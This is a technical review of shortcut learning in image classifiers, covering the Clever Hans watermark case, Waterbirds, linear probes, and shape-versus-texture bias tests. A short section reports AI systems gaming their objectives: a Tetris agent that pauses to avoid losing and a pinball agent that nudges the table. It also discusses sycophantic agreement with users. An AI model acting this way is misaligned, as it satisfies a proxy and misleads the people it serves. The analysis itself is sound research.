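# Texture, shape and other shortcut features in neural networks, and what internal representations reveal about them

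## What a shortcut is, and how one looks for it inside a network

In shortcut learning, a machine-learning model gets the right answers by relying on a property that merely accompanied those answers in its training data. Such a model does well on new data of the same kind but fails when the property no longer accompanies the right answer. Researchers have found shortcut learning in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and game-playing agents, and they also describe it in terms of spurious correlations, confounders or Clever Hans behaviour. They study it by altering the input to see whether the answer changes, and by examining the numbers a network computes to produce its answer.

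In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs covering twenty object categories. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's source tag near the bottom edge, and a map of the pixels behind each answer showed that the classifier depended on it. The classifier stopped answering "horse" when the researchers cut the tag out of a tagged horse picture, and its answer changed from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari. The pictures came from Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the benchmark's organisers nor its participants noticed the tags for many years.

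This classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that is not a neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with a deep neural network. The Fisher vector model relied on the watermark and the network barely reacted to it, yet their average precision on the horse category was similar, at 80.45 and 81.60 per cent respectively. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks true examples above false ones.

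The name Clever Hans comes from a real horse. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited Hans in Germany as an animal that could calculate and tap out the results with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not, and he also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Questioners unknowingly tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he stopped on that signal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on interpreting language models, compares the two horse stories, in both of which a record of correct answers was no evidence of how the answers came about.

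### Cues, core features and shortcut features

A cue is a property of the input, such as texture, outline, colour, background or a watermark. A feature is something the model has learned to compute from the input. A core feature tracks what the task is meant to measure. A shortcut feature (many papers call it a "spurious feature") predicts the label in training but fails when conditions change.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a toy case that shows why ordinary test accuracy cannot expose a shortcut. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture the star sat at the top right or bottom left and the moon at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. At least three rules therefore fit the data: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by position. New pictures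 made in the same way fit all of these rules equally well, so no score on them can tell which rule the network has learned. When the experimenters broke the link between position and shape, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The network had learned position. (A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken that particular shortcut.)

Standard test sets have the same defect. Practitioners usually shuffle one dataset and hold back part of it for testing, so any feature that correlates with the label in the training data also correlates with it in the test data.

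Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task. In an example from the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the habitat is irrelevant to recognising the kind of bird, and the bird is irrelevant to recognising the habitat. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) ran the experiment with each task in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as ducks being near water, from those that careless collection puts into a dataset, such as the tags on the horse pictures. Better sampling can remove the dataset artefacts, but it doesn't change the correlations in the world.

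### Waterbirds

The bird example comes from a test dataset used throughout this field. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasted each onto a new background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95 per cent of each kind appear against the matching background. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper that uses the benchmark, lists the size of each group. The last column of the table below is an invented result, included only to show the arithmetic.

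| Group | Training images | Correct out of 100 test images (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 78 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 55 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 95 |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four group accuracies, here 55 per cent. The plain average over the 400 test images is about 82 per cent. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group by its share of the training set, which gives an average of 96.8 per cent here. Waterbirds on land make up little more than one per cent of the weight, so misclassifying all of them would lower this average by about one percentage point.

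Because most birds in the training set appear on their usual background, a rule that uses only the background labels 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95 per cent) correctly. Training also pushes a network to fit the remaining 240, but a large network can memorise those one by one. Sagawa and colleagues' standard network fitted every training image and still got only 60.0 per cent right in its worst test group, against 97.3 per cent on average. Their test set places each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds (2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each), so that the combinations that are rare in training have enough test images for a stable estimate.

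Worst-group accuracy is still an indirect sign of reliance, which means the degree to which a network's output changes when a given feature changes. Waterbirds of any sort are scarce in the training set, and a low figure for waterbirds on land may partly come from that. A definition by Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, gets closer by comparing pairs of inputs. Take pairs of images with the same kind of bird on different backgrounds. Record how often the model gives both images the same label, subtract how often their true labels agree, and call the result S. Do the same for pairs with the same background and different birds, and call that S(bird). The background is a shortcut relative to the bird if S is the smaller number, and the shortcut bias is

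(S(bird) − S) / 2.

A model that relies only on the background never gives the first kind of pair the same label, although the true labels always agree, so S = 0 − 1 = −1. It always gives the second kind the same label, although the true labels never agree, so S(bird) = 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is 1, its maximum. For a model that relies only on the bird, both quantities and the bias are 0.

On this definition, a shortcut is a relation between two features and a particular model. The definition is also very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut relative to it. The size of the bias is therefore much more informative than the mere existence of a shortcut in their sense.

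### Reading a layer

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, that list into another, and so on through its layers. Each number, or activation, is typically a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, with negative results set to zero. A layer's representation of an input is the list of activations it produces for that input. In ResNet-50, an image network common in this research, the last list before the final layer has 2,048 entries. For each class, the final layer multiplies every entry by a weight and adds up the products. The class with the highest total is the network's answer.

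A concept such as "water background" need not correspond to any single entry in the list, so researchers look for it in the list as a whole. They most often use a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed as a general tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. To train a probe, researchers run labelled images through the finished network, store the representation *h* at some layer, and train a separate classifier on the stored representations. The classifier learns weights *w* and a constant *c* such that *w·h + c* is positive for water backgrounds and negative for land. Probing doesn't change the network, which is why Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers.

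A linear probe's accuracy on held-out images measures how well a linear rule can recover a concept from a given layer. Probes for object classes in ResNet-50 were wrong on 99 per cent of validation images at the input and on 31 per cent after the last block of layers. Later layers are computed from earlier ones, so they cannot hold more information about the image, but they make that information more accessible to a linear rule.

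A probe's score has to be compared with a baseline. Alain and Bengio found that in a small digit-recognition network, even untrained layers with random weights reduced the probe's error from 8 to 2 per cent. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes another control, in which experimenters retrain the probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. A small difference suggests that the probe has memorised its training examples.

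A difference-of-means direction is a direction in activation space, found by subtracting the average representation of images that lack a concept from the average representation of images that have it. This requires no training. The further a new representation lies along the direction, the more the image resembles those with the concept. An experimenter can also add the direction to a representation, or subtract it, to see what changes.

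The direction contains every difference between the two sets of images, including unintended ones. In the Waterbirds training set, 85 per cent of the images with water backgrounds show a waterbird, compared with under 2 per cent of those with land backgrounds. A "background" direction computed from these images is therefore also largely a direction for bird type, unless the experimenter balances the groups first.

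Probes and mean differences both require a concept that somebody has already thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary and then rebuilds the original from them:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + constant,

where the *d*'s are directions and nearly all of the *a*'s are zero for any one input. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt version and, in the usual design, activity in the *a*'s. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and give it a name, which is a hypothesis that needs a test of its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method to decades of work on sparse coding and note that by mid-2024 it had reached models with billions of parameters. They also list its known faults,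 among them dead entries, duplicates, and entries that vary with the random starting point of training.

### Encoded and used

A representation encodes a concept if someone can recover the concept from the activations. Whether the network's answer depends on it is a separate matter, and a two-number example makes the gap exact. Suppose the last representation of a Waterbirds image is *h* = (*b*, *g*), where *b* is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and *g* is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The final layer computes

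*s* = *w*₁*b* + *w*₂*g*

and the answer is "waterbird" when *s* is positive. Let the weights be *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0. A probe recovers the background from *g* without a single error. Yet swapping a land background for water raises *g* by 2 and *s* by 2*w*₂, which is zero. The network carries the background and makes no use of it.

Now let *w*₂ = 2. The representation is the same and the probe's accuracy is still perfect, but a waterbird on land gets *s* = 1 − 2 = −1 and the wrong label. With *w*₂ = 0.5, the same bird gets *s* = 0.5 and the right label, though by a smaller margin than with *w*₂ = 0. A network can therefore rely on the background to different degrees, and can rely on it somewhat without mislabeling any of the images at hand.

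A failed probe is also ambiguous, because a linear probe can miss information that *h* contains. For example, *h* completely determines the product *bg*, which indicates whether bird and background match, but no linear probe can recover it. The matching images occupy two opposite corners of a square and the mismatched images occupy the other two, so a straight line can classify at most three of the four corners correctly.

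In practice, too, a probe can find information that the network does not use. Belinkov attributes this to training the network and the probe in separate steps, so that the probe's success establishes only a correlation. He cites an experiment on language tasks that he ran with Ravichander and Hovy. They built training sets in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting networks. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the network causally uses it.

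Probes can still provide some evidence about what a network uses. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that when a property was easier to extract, the network's predictions tended to be consistent with it. This correlation is a reason to run a further test by changing the input, activations or weights and checking whether the answer changes. A network can also encode the right feature but rely on another. Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks that answer largely by background often encode the bird quite well, and that the problem comes from their last layer weighting the background heavily.

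### From birds to values

Value-relevant behaviour is behaviour that people judge by whether it serves an intended goal or norm, such as honesty, fairness or helpfulness. A proxy feature is a shortcut feature in such behaviour, for instance agreement with the user used as a substitute for helpfulness. Geirhos and colleagues already apply the idea of shortcuts to such behaviour. Their examples include an algorithm that paused Tetris to avoid losing, and an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men and could infer an applicant's gender from the name of a women's college.

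The comparison with vision is apt when someone can describe the intended behaviour without mentioning the cue, and can construct cases where the cue and the intended behaviour conflict. For example, when a user states a false belief and asks for an opinion, agreement and accuracy call for different replies, just as the background and the bird suggest different labels when a duck stands in a forest.

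The term "shortcut" is much less apt when the training signal is itself at fault. A Waterbirds label depends only on the bird's species, so the 240 training images whose backgrounds don't match the birds count against the shortcut, and more of them would help correct the model. The hiring tool learned from past human decisions. If those decisions favoured men, a model that reproduced them perfectly would also discriminate, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce its use of the proxy. The same is true of a chatbot if the people who rate its answers reward agreement for its own sake.

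It can also be hard to say what anyone intended a network to learn. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that learned to play video pinball by nudging the table, without ever using the flippers. Its scores were excellent, though a physical machine would probably have registered a tilt and ended the game. The researchers point out that, judged by the reward it was trained on, the network had found a clever strategy and was not cheating. Calling that strategy a proxy assumes an intention that was not part of the reward.

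Geirhos and colleagues concede that for complex problems the intended solution is mostly impossible to formalise, and helpfulness is surely such a problem. Agreeing with a user who is right is part of being helpful, so a test for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy) has to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement before counting cases. The bird pictures didn't require this step, because a lake in the background is not part of the duck.

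## Tests that set an object's shape against its texture

In the Waterbirds pictures, the misleading cue is the background, which an experimenter can replace without changing the bird. Texture is harder to separate from an object because it covers the object's surface. A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, and a network that labels the photograph "cat" may be using either. To find out which, an experimenter needs pictures that combine the outline of one kind of object with the surface of another.

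Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which an object's shape conflicts with its texture. CNNs are convolutional neural networks, and ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.3 million for training. Networks could still classify pictures whose overall shape experimenters had scrambled, yet they did poorly on sketches. These results fitted badly with the common assumption that CNNs detect edges first, combine them into parts such as wheels, and finally recognise the shape of a whole object such as a car.

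### The conflict images

Geirhos and colleagues began with simpler tests that used black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks were much less accurate than people on these images. That alone proves little, because the networks had learned from photographs and tend to fail on any unfamiliar kind of image. The researchers wanted test images that looked more like photographs but combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

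They used style transfer, an algorithm that combines the layout of one image with the surface pattern of another. It runs both images through a trained convolutional network and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image to match both the first image's filter responses at each position, which preserves the outlines, and the second image's correlations between filters, taken over the whole image. Those correlations contain no information about position, so the new image takes on the second image's surface pattern but not its layout.

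The outlines came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car, bottle and elephant. The surfaces came from 48 texture images, three per category. Animal textures were patches of skin or fur, and textures for manufactured objects were mostly images of many of the objects together, such as rows of bottles. The researchers kept only source images that all four networks under test classified correctly. They combined every outline category with every texture category five times, which gave 1,280 images. Their analysis excluded the 80 images whose outline and texture came from the same category.

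The study ran nine experiments with 97 people, but only ten people took part in the main comparison. On each trial, they saw a conflict image for a fraction of a second, then a patch of visual noise, and had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16, all convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 64 per cent to "Indian elephant" for an image of a tabby cat with an elephant's skin.

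In a control experiment, the researchers filled silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer. People still favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on how the images combine shape and texture.

### The shape-bias score

The percentages above are values of shape bias, which is the share of shape matches among all answers that match either cue:

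shape bias = shape matches / (shape matches + texture matches).

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report that their own ResNet-50 named the shape category in 11.7 per cent of the 1,200 conflict images (about 140) and the texture category in 48.4 per cent (about 581). Its shape bias is therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5 per cent. The other 39.9 per cent of its answers (about 479) matched neither cue and don't enter the score.

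A higher score can therefore mean that a network recognises more shapes, or only that it recognises fewer textures. Many later disputes over the measure are about this ambiguity.

### What happens when texture stops being useful

One explanation for the texture bias is that texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. Evidence for this comes from BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge built by modifying ResNet-50 so that each feature depends on only a small square of the image. The squares are at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version, in an image 224 pixels wide. These networks can detect fur or a wheel rim, but they cannot learn how distant parts of an object are arranged. Even the version with 9-pixel squares ranked the correct class in its top five for 70 per cent of ImageNet test images.

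Geirhos and colleagues then made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which texture no longer indicates the class but the larger outlines mostly remain. They repainted every photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and kept the original label. The table gives the percentage of test images for which the correct class was among the top five guesses, for networks trained and tested on the same dataset.

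| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Small patches are enough to classify much of ImageNet, but they are nearly useless once the textures are removed. ResNet-50 transferred much better from stylised images to ordinary photographs than the reverse. It scored 82.6 per cent on photographs after training on stylised images, but only 16.4 per cent on stylised images after training on photographs. Training on stylised images instead of photographs also raised its shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent. The architecture was the same in both cases, so it does not force the network to classify by texture.

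Training on stylised images also made ResNet-50 more robust to most of the distortions the researchers tried, including noise and reduced contrast, but more sensitive to blur. They attribute the robustness to the shape-based representation, arguing that noise, rain or snow disturbs a texture more easily than an outline. However, on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, the network trained only on stylised images had an error score of 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. Training on ordinary and stylised images together reduced the error to 69.3. Object detection also improved clearly with the mixture but not with stylised images alone. Some of the benefit may therefore come from more varied training images rather than from shape itself.

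Texture can be a core feature of a task rather than a shortcut, as it is in identifying dog breeds. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard network with one whose filters cover a wider area, a change that favours shape. They retrained only the last layer for each task. The shape-biased network gained 3.1 percentage points on sketches and 2.1 on silhouettes, but its accuracy on dog breeds fell from 71.5 to 45.0 per cent. Many breeds have similar outlines, and their coats help distinguish them.

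### Where the bias comes from

Hermann and colleagues tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on images with conflicting cues, labeled by shape in some runs and by texture in others. The cleanest comparison used Navon figures, which are large letters made up of small copies of another letter, so the "shape" and the "texture" are both letters and differ only in scale. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned the large letter with less data and in less time.

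The researchers therefore looked for the cause in ordinary ImageNet training, and found much of it in random cropping, a routine step that adds variety to the training images. Practitioners cut a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area, and enlarge it to full size. Such a piece may show plenty of fur but no complete outline. When Hermann and colleagues used a fixed central crop instead, shape bias rose in all four networks they tested. In ResNet-50 it rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6 to 70.7 per cent.

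They also altered the training photographs in ways that resemble natural variation in lighting and focus. Each row of the next table adds one of these changes to ResNet-50's training and keeps the changes from the rows above. All figures are percentages, and accuracy counts only the network's first guess.

| Training | Shape matches | Texture matches | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
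| Standard | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| + colour distortion | 15.3 | 44.2 | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 17.2 | 38.8 | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| + alterations applied more often | 33.3 | 27.1 | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| + training three times as long | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

Shape matches more than tripled, so the higher score isn't just due to a loss of texture recognition. Accuracy on a separate set of hand-drawn sketches also rose, from 22.4 to 30.5 per cent. Colour distortion and blur didn't lower accuracy on ImageNet, and most of the 5.5 points lost overall came with the larger crops and the steps after them. This is to be expected if texture is a useful cue on ImageNet, where the test photographs resemble the training photographs.

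The training objective had a smaller effect. SimCLR, a method that uses no class labels, trains a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same photograph. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 37.0 per cent, against 21.9 for ordinary training with labels. But SimCLR alters its photographs heavily, and when Hermann and colleagues applied the same alterations to training with labels, shape bias was 40.4 per cent. Architecture also made some difference, though replacing every convolution in ResNet-50 with a form of local attention changed the score little (20.2 per cent, against 23.2 for the comparison network). CORnet-S, designed to resemble the visual system of primates, scored 20.3 per cent. Even in strongly texture-biased networks, Hermann and colleagues could recover an object's shape from the later layers.

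Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, disputes this account and argues that the architecture is the cause. Convolutional filters respond to small neighbourhoods, and pooling merges the responses of neighbouring positions, which discards the exact spatial relations that make up a shape. Kayyam trained small networks on images where every square had a striped surface and every circle a dotted one, so either shape or texture was enough to classify them. When Kayyam reversed the pairing, the networks classified the images by texture.

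This result is compatible with the Navon experiment, in which Hermann and colleagues made one cue the label and the other irrelevant, and found that networks can learn shape when they have to. Kayyam let both cues predict the label and found that the networks relied on texture. The evidence that convolution in particular causes this preference is weaker, because Kayyam's comparison included a network with no convolutions, which also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Stripes and dots may simply be easier to tell apart than small squares and circles.

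### Vision transformers and models that use language

Much of the research since then has moved to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to let each patch's representation draw on those of distant patches. One of the best known is the image encoder of CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with their captions. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured its shape bias at about 60 per cent. They also tested vision-language models, which pass an image encoder's output to a language model. When models from 2023 and early 2024 answered multiple-choice questions about the conflict images, their shape bias ranged from 47.9 per cent for GPT-4V to 73.8 per cent for a version of InstructBLIP. Models with larger language models did not score consistently higher.

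Most of these models used CLIP's encoder, so Gavrikov and colleagues could examine the language model's effect by comparing each complete model with its own encoder. Shape bias in the complete models was up to 9.5 points lower or 7.4 points higher than in their encoders. The encoder's output evidently contains information about both shape and texture, but the models whose internal confidence scores could be inspected assigned nearly all the confidence to a single answer. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, one of these models, the two highest-ranked answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7 per cent of cases.

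The wording of the question also affected shape bias. An automated search found prompts that varied the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 from 49 to 72 per cent with little change in accuracy. The search used the test images themselves, so the range shows what is possible rather than what a typical prompt would do. Even so, the network's reliance on a cue clearly changed while its weights stayed the same. People can be steered to a similar degree. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and name the texture, their shape bias fell from 96 to about 70 per cent.

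Learning from language seems to favour shape, though the evidence has gaps. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed an open version of CLIP through its training and found that its strong initial texture bias gradually declined, but this was one model, and other things changed as it trained. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) compares image networks trained with and without guidance from language, on a new set of conflict images, and reports a marked shift towards shape in the guided ones. Other kinds of training can also favour shape. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), models trained to generate images leaned much more towards shape than standard convolutional networks did, although the results varied considerably between object categories.

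The largest gains came from changing the training images. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) first showed networks blurred images with low contrast and weak colour, then gradually improved the images as human vision improves between birth and the age of 25. With a dataset of 1.5 million photographs, this raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 34 to 90 per cent, which is within the human range. A milder version reached 70 per cent and was slightly more accurate than ordinary training. The method also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

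When Lu and colleagues then tested the parts of their method separately, blur alone produced a shape bias of 41 per cent and the contrast schedule alone produced 73 per cent. Their contrast filter removes the weaker components of an image, which carry much of the fine texture, and keeps the stronger ones, which mostly carry the outlines of objects. These results are good evidence for Hermann and colleagues' view that the images a network is trained on matter more than its design.

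### How far the score can be trusted

Style transfer covers the whole picture, including the white space around the object, so a conflict image that combines a cat's shape with elephant skin can contain far more skin than would fit inside the cat's outline. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) made the background of each conflict image white and then gradually restored it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the amount of background texture, so part of the measured bias is a response to how much texture the picture contains.

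The way participants responded may also have biased the human results towards shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that participants answered by clicking on icons. An icon shows an object's shape, so an undecided participant may have picked the one that resembled the outline in the image.

A high score also doesn't establish that a network perceives whole shapes. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) built pairs of pictures by arranging the same 16 square pieces in two ways, for example to form a wolf and an elephant. A network gets credit only if it names both correctly. Ignoring texture doesn't help, because the pieces are identical and only their arrangement differs. BagNets, which cannot use the arrangement, scored between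 1.4 and 5.5 per cent, compared with a little over 1 per cent for guessing.

Across 86 networks, the anagram score and shape bias were only moderately correlated (0.64). Training on stylised images greatly raised shape bias but barely changed the anagram score, so these networks may be responding to local pieces of contour. Lu and colleagues found something similar with abstract shapes hidden in scenes. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images recognised 14 per cent of the shapes, compared with 9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 36 per cent for the group's own network. Anagram scores can also differ widely between networks with similar ImageNet accuracy. A vision transformer trained on class labels scored 24 per cent and one of the same size trained on images with text scored 78 per cent, though their ImageNet accuracies were within two percentage points.

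Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the most extensive case against the conflict images in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They showed people the cues and measured how much they agreed about what they saw, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. If people often cannot tell what a texture is supposed to be, they have little choice but to answer by shape, which may explain part of the 95.9 per cent in the original experiment.

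They object that the formula ignores how often a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures has a shape bias of 80 per cent, and so does one that gets 80 per cent of shapes and 20 per cent of textures. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. Across many ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, the top answer among all classes matched the shape in an average of 4 per cent of conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent. With answers restricted to the test's own categories, the averages were 20 and 30 per cent. The formula gives a shape bias of 16 per cent for the first pair of averages and 40 per cent for the second, although the networks and images were the same.

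These problems may explain why researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the test. When Kim and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training, those with more texture bias were more accurate on ImageNet. When they instead compared different architectures trained with the same method, the networks with more shape bias were more accurate.

The replacement dataset, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten categories are recognisable mainly by shape, such as an hourglass, and ten mainly by texture, such as a strawberry. Each image isolates one cue as far as possible, and human agreement rises to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The network's score on each image is 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the correct class among all its answers, so first place scores 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The network's shape sensitivity is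 its average score on the shape images, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture images. Dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of the two gives a preference score comparable to the old one.

The standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 49 per cent on this test, compared with 77 per cent on the conflict images. More accurate versions of ResNet-50 tend to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to tiny alterations designed to mislead it, has no significant effect on preference here, although it looked like one of the best ways to increase shape bias on the conflict images.

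Kim and colleagues validated REFINED-BIAS partly by checking that its results matched their expectations about what each training method should do, which could be wrong. One comparison, on training meant to encourage the use of shape, included only three networks. More fundamentally, REFINED-BIAS presents shape and texture separately, so it measures how well a network can use each cue when nothing contradicts it. A network that uses both equally well could still classify by texture whenever the two disagree.

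## Tests that remove one cue at a time

Conflict images test which cue a network prefers when two cues point to different classes. Ordinary photographs rarely contain such conflicts, so this preference alone doesn't show how much the network's accuracy on them depends on either cue. To measure that reliance, experimenters weaken one cue, leave the others as intact as they can, and record how much accuracy drops.

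Burgert and colleagues applied this method to shape, texture and colour, and concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. They removed cues rather than putting them in conflict because they had three objections to the images that Geirhos and colleagues used.

### What the conflict images mix together

The texture images also contained the objects' colours and pieces of their outlines. If a picture combines a boat's outline with the "texture" of chairs, a network that labels it "chair" may therefore be responding partly to the chairs' shape.

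Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, and several groups have measured how much this affects shape bias. Max Wolff and Stuart Wolff, in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, made the background white, and ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 21 to 66 per cent. When they also shrank the object to half its size, it reached 88 per cent. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, gradually faded out the background and found a smaller effect. Shape bias rose in every network, but their ResNet-50 came to favour shape only slightly, and only once the background was completely white. Doshi and colleagues found that whitening the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did. Background texture clearly lowers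 measured shape bias, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

The last complaint is that the icons participants clicked on may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues used written category names instead. But they showed people no conflict images, so their study did not measure how much the icons influenced the original result.

### The removal experiment

Burgert and colleagues took 800 photographs from ImageNet, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories, and altered them in three ways:

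- Patch shuffling cuts a photograph into a grid of equal squares and puts them back in random order. With a 3 × 3 grid, each square is about 75 pixels wide. This breaks up the object's outline but can leave an ear or a wheel whole, and the researchers call it removing global shape. A 6 × 6 grid has squares about 37 pixels wide and cuts up most of the parts too, which they call removing local shape.
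- Bilateral filtering replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and gives more weight to those of similar colour. Fur becomes smooth. Pixels across an outline usually differ in colour and so count for little, which keeps the outline fairly sharp.
- Grayscale conversion removes colour and keeps brightness.

Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any given photograph, for a fifth of a second, and then chose a category name or a button marked "not clear". The networks classified the same pictures. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that each kept.

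| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP's image encoder | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

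The standard ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when the squares of the finer grid were shuffled, but only a fifth when the filter smoothed the texture. A network that classified mainly by surface pattern should keep most of its accuracy after shuffling, because each square keeps its pattern.

The newer training recipe more than doubled what ResNet-50 kept without local shape, so the architecture alone does not determine this weakness. Much of the gain may come from CutMix, a part of the recipe that pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another and so accustoms a network to broken outlines. According to the training settings that Burgert and colleagues list, all eight networks trained with CutMix kept at least 44 per cent of their accuracy without local shape, while the four trained without it kept at most 42 per cent. These networks differ in many other ways,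 so the pattern is only suggestive. The researchers acknowledge that similarities between the training and test alterations may affect their results.

Shuffling also adds seams between the squares. As a control, the researchers drew the seams of an 8 × 8 grid onto unshuffled photographs. The standard ResNet-50 scored 54 per cent on these and 7 per cent on shuffled ones. The seams alone lowered the score a lot, but rearranging the squares lowered it much more.

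The scoring rule mattered less. In the main experiment, an answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above one half. When the researchers scored the top answer regardless of its probability, the standard ResNet-50's score without local shape rose from 28 to 36 per cent, still far below its score without texture.

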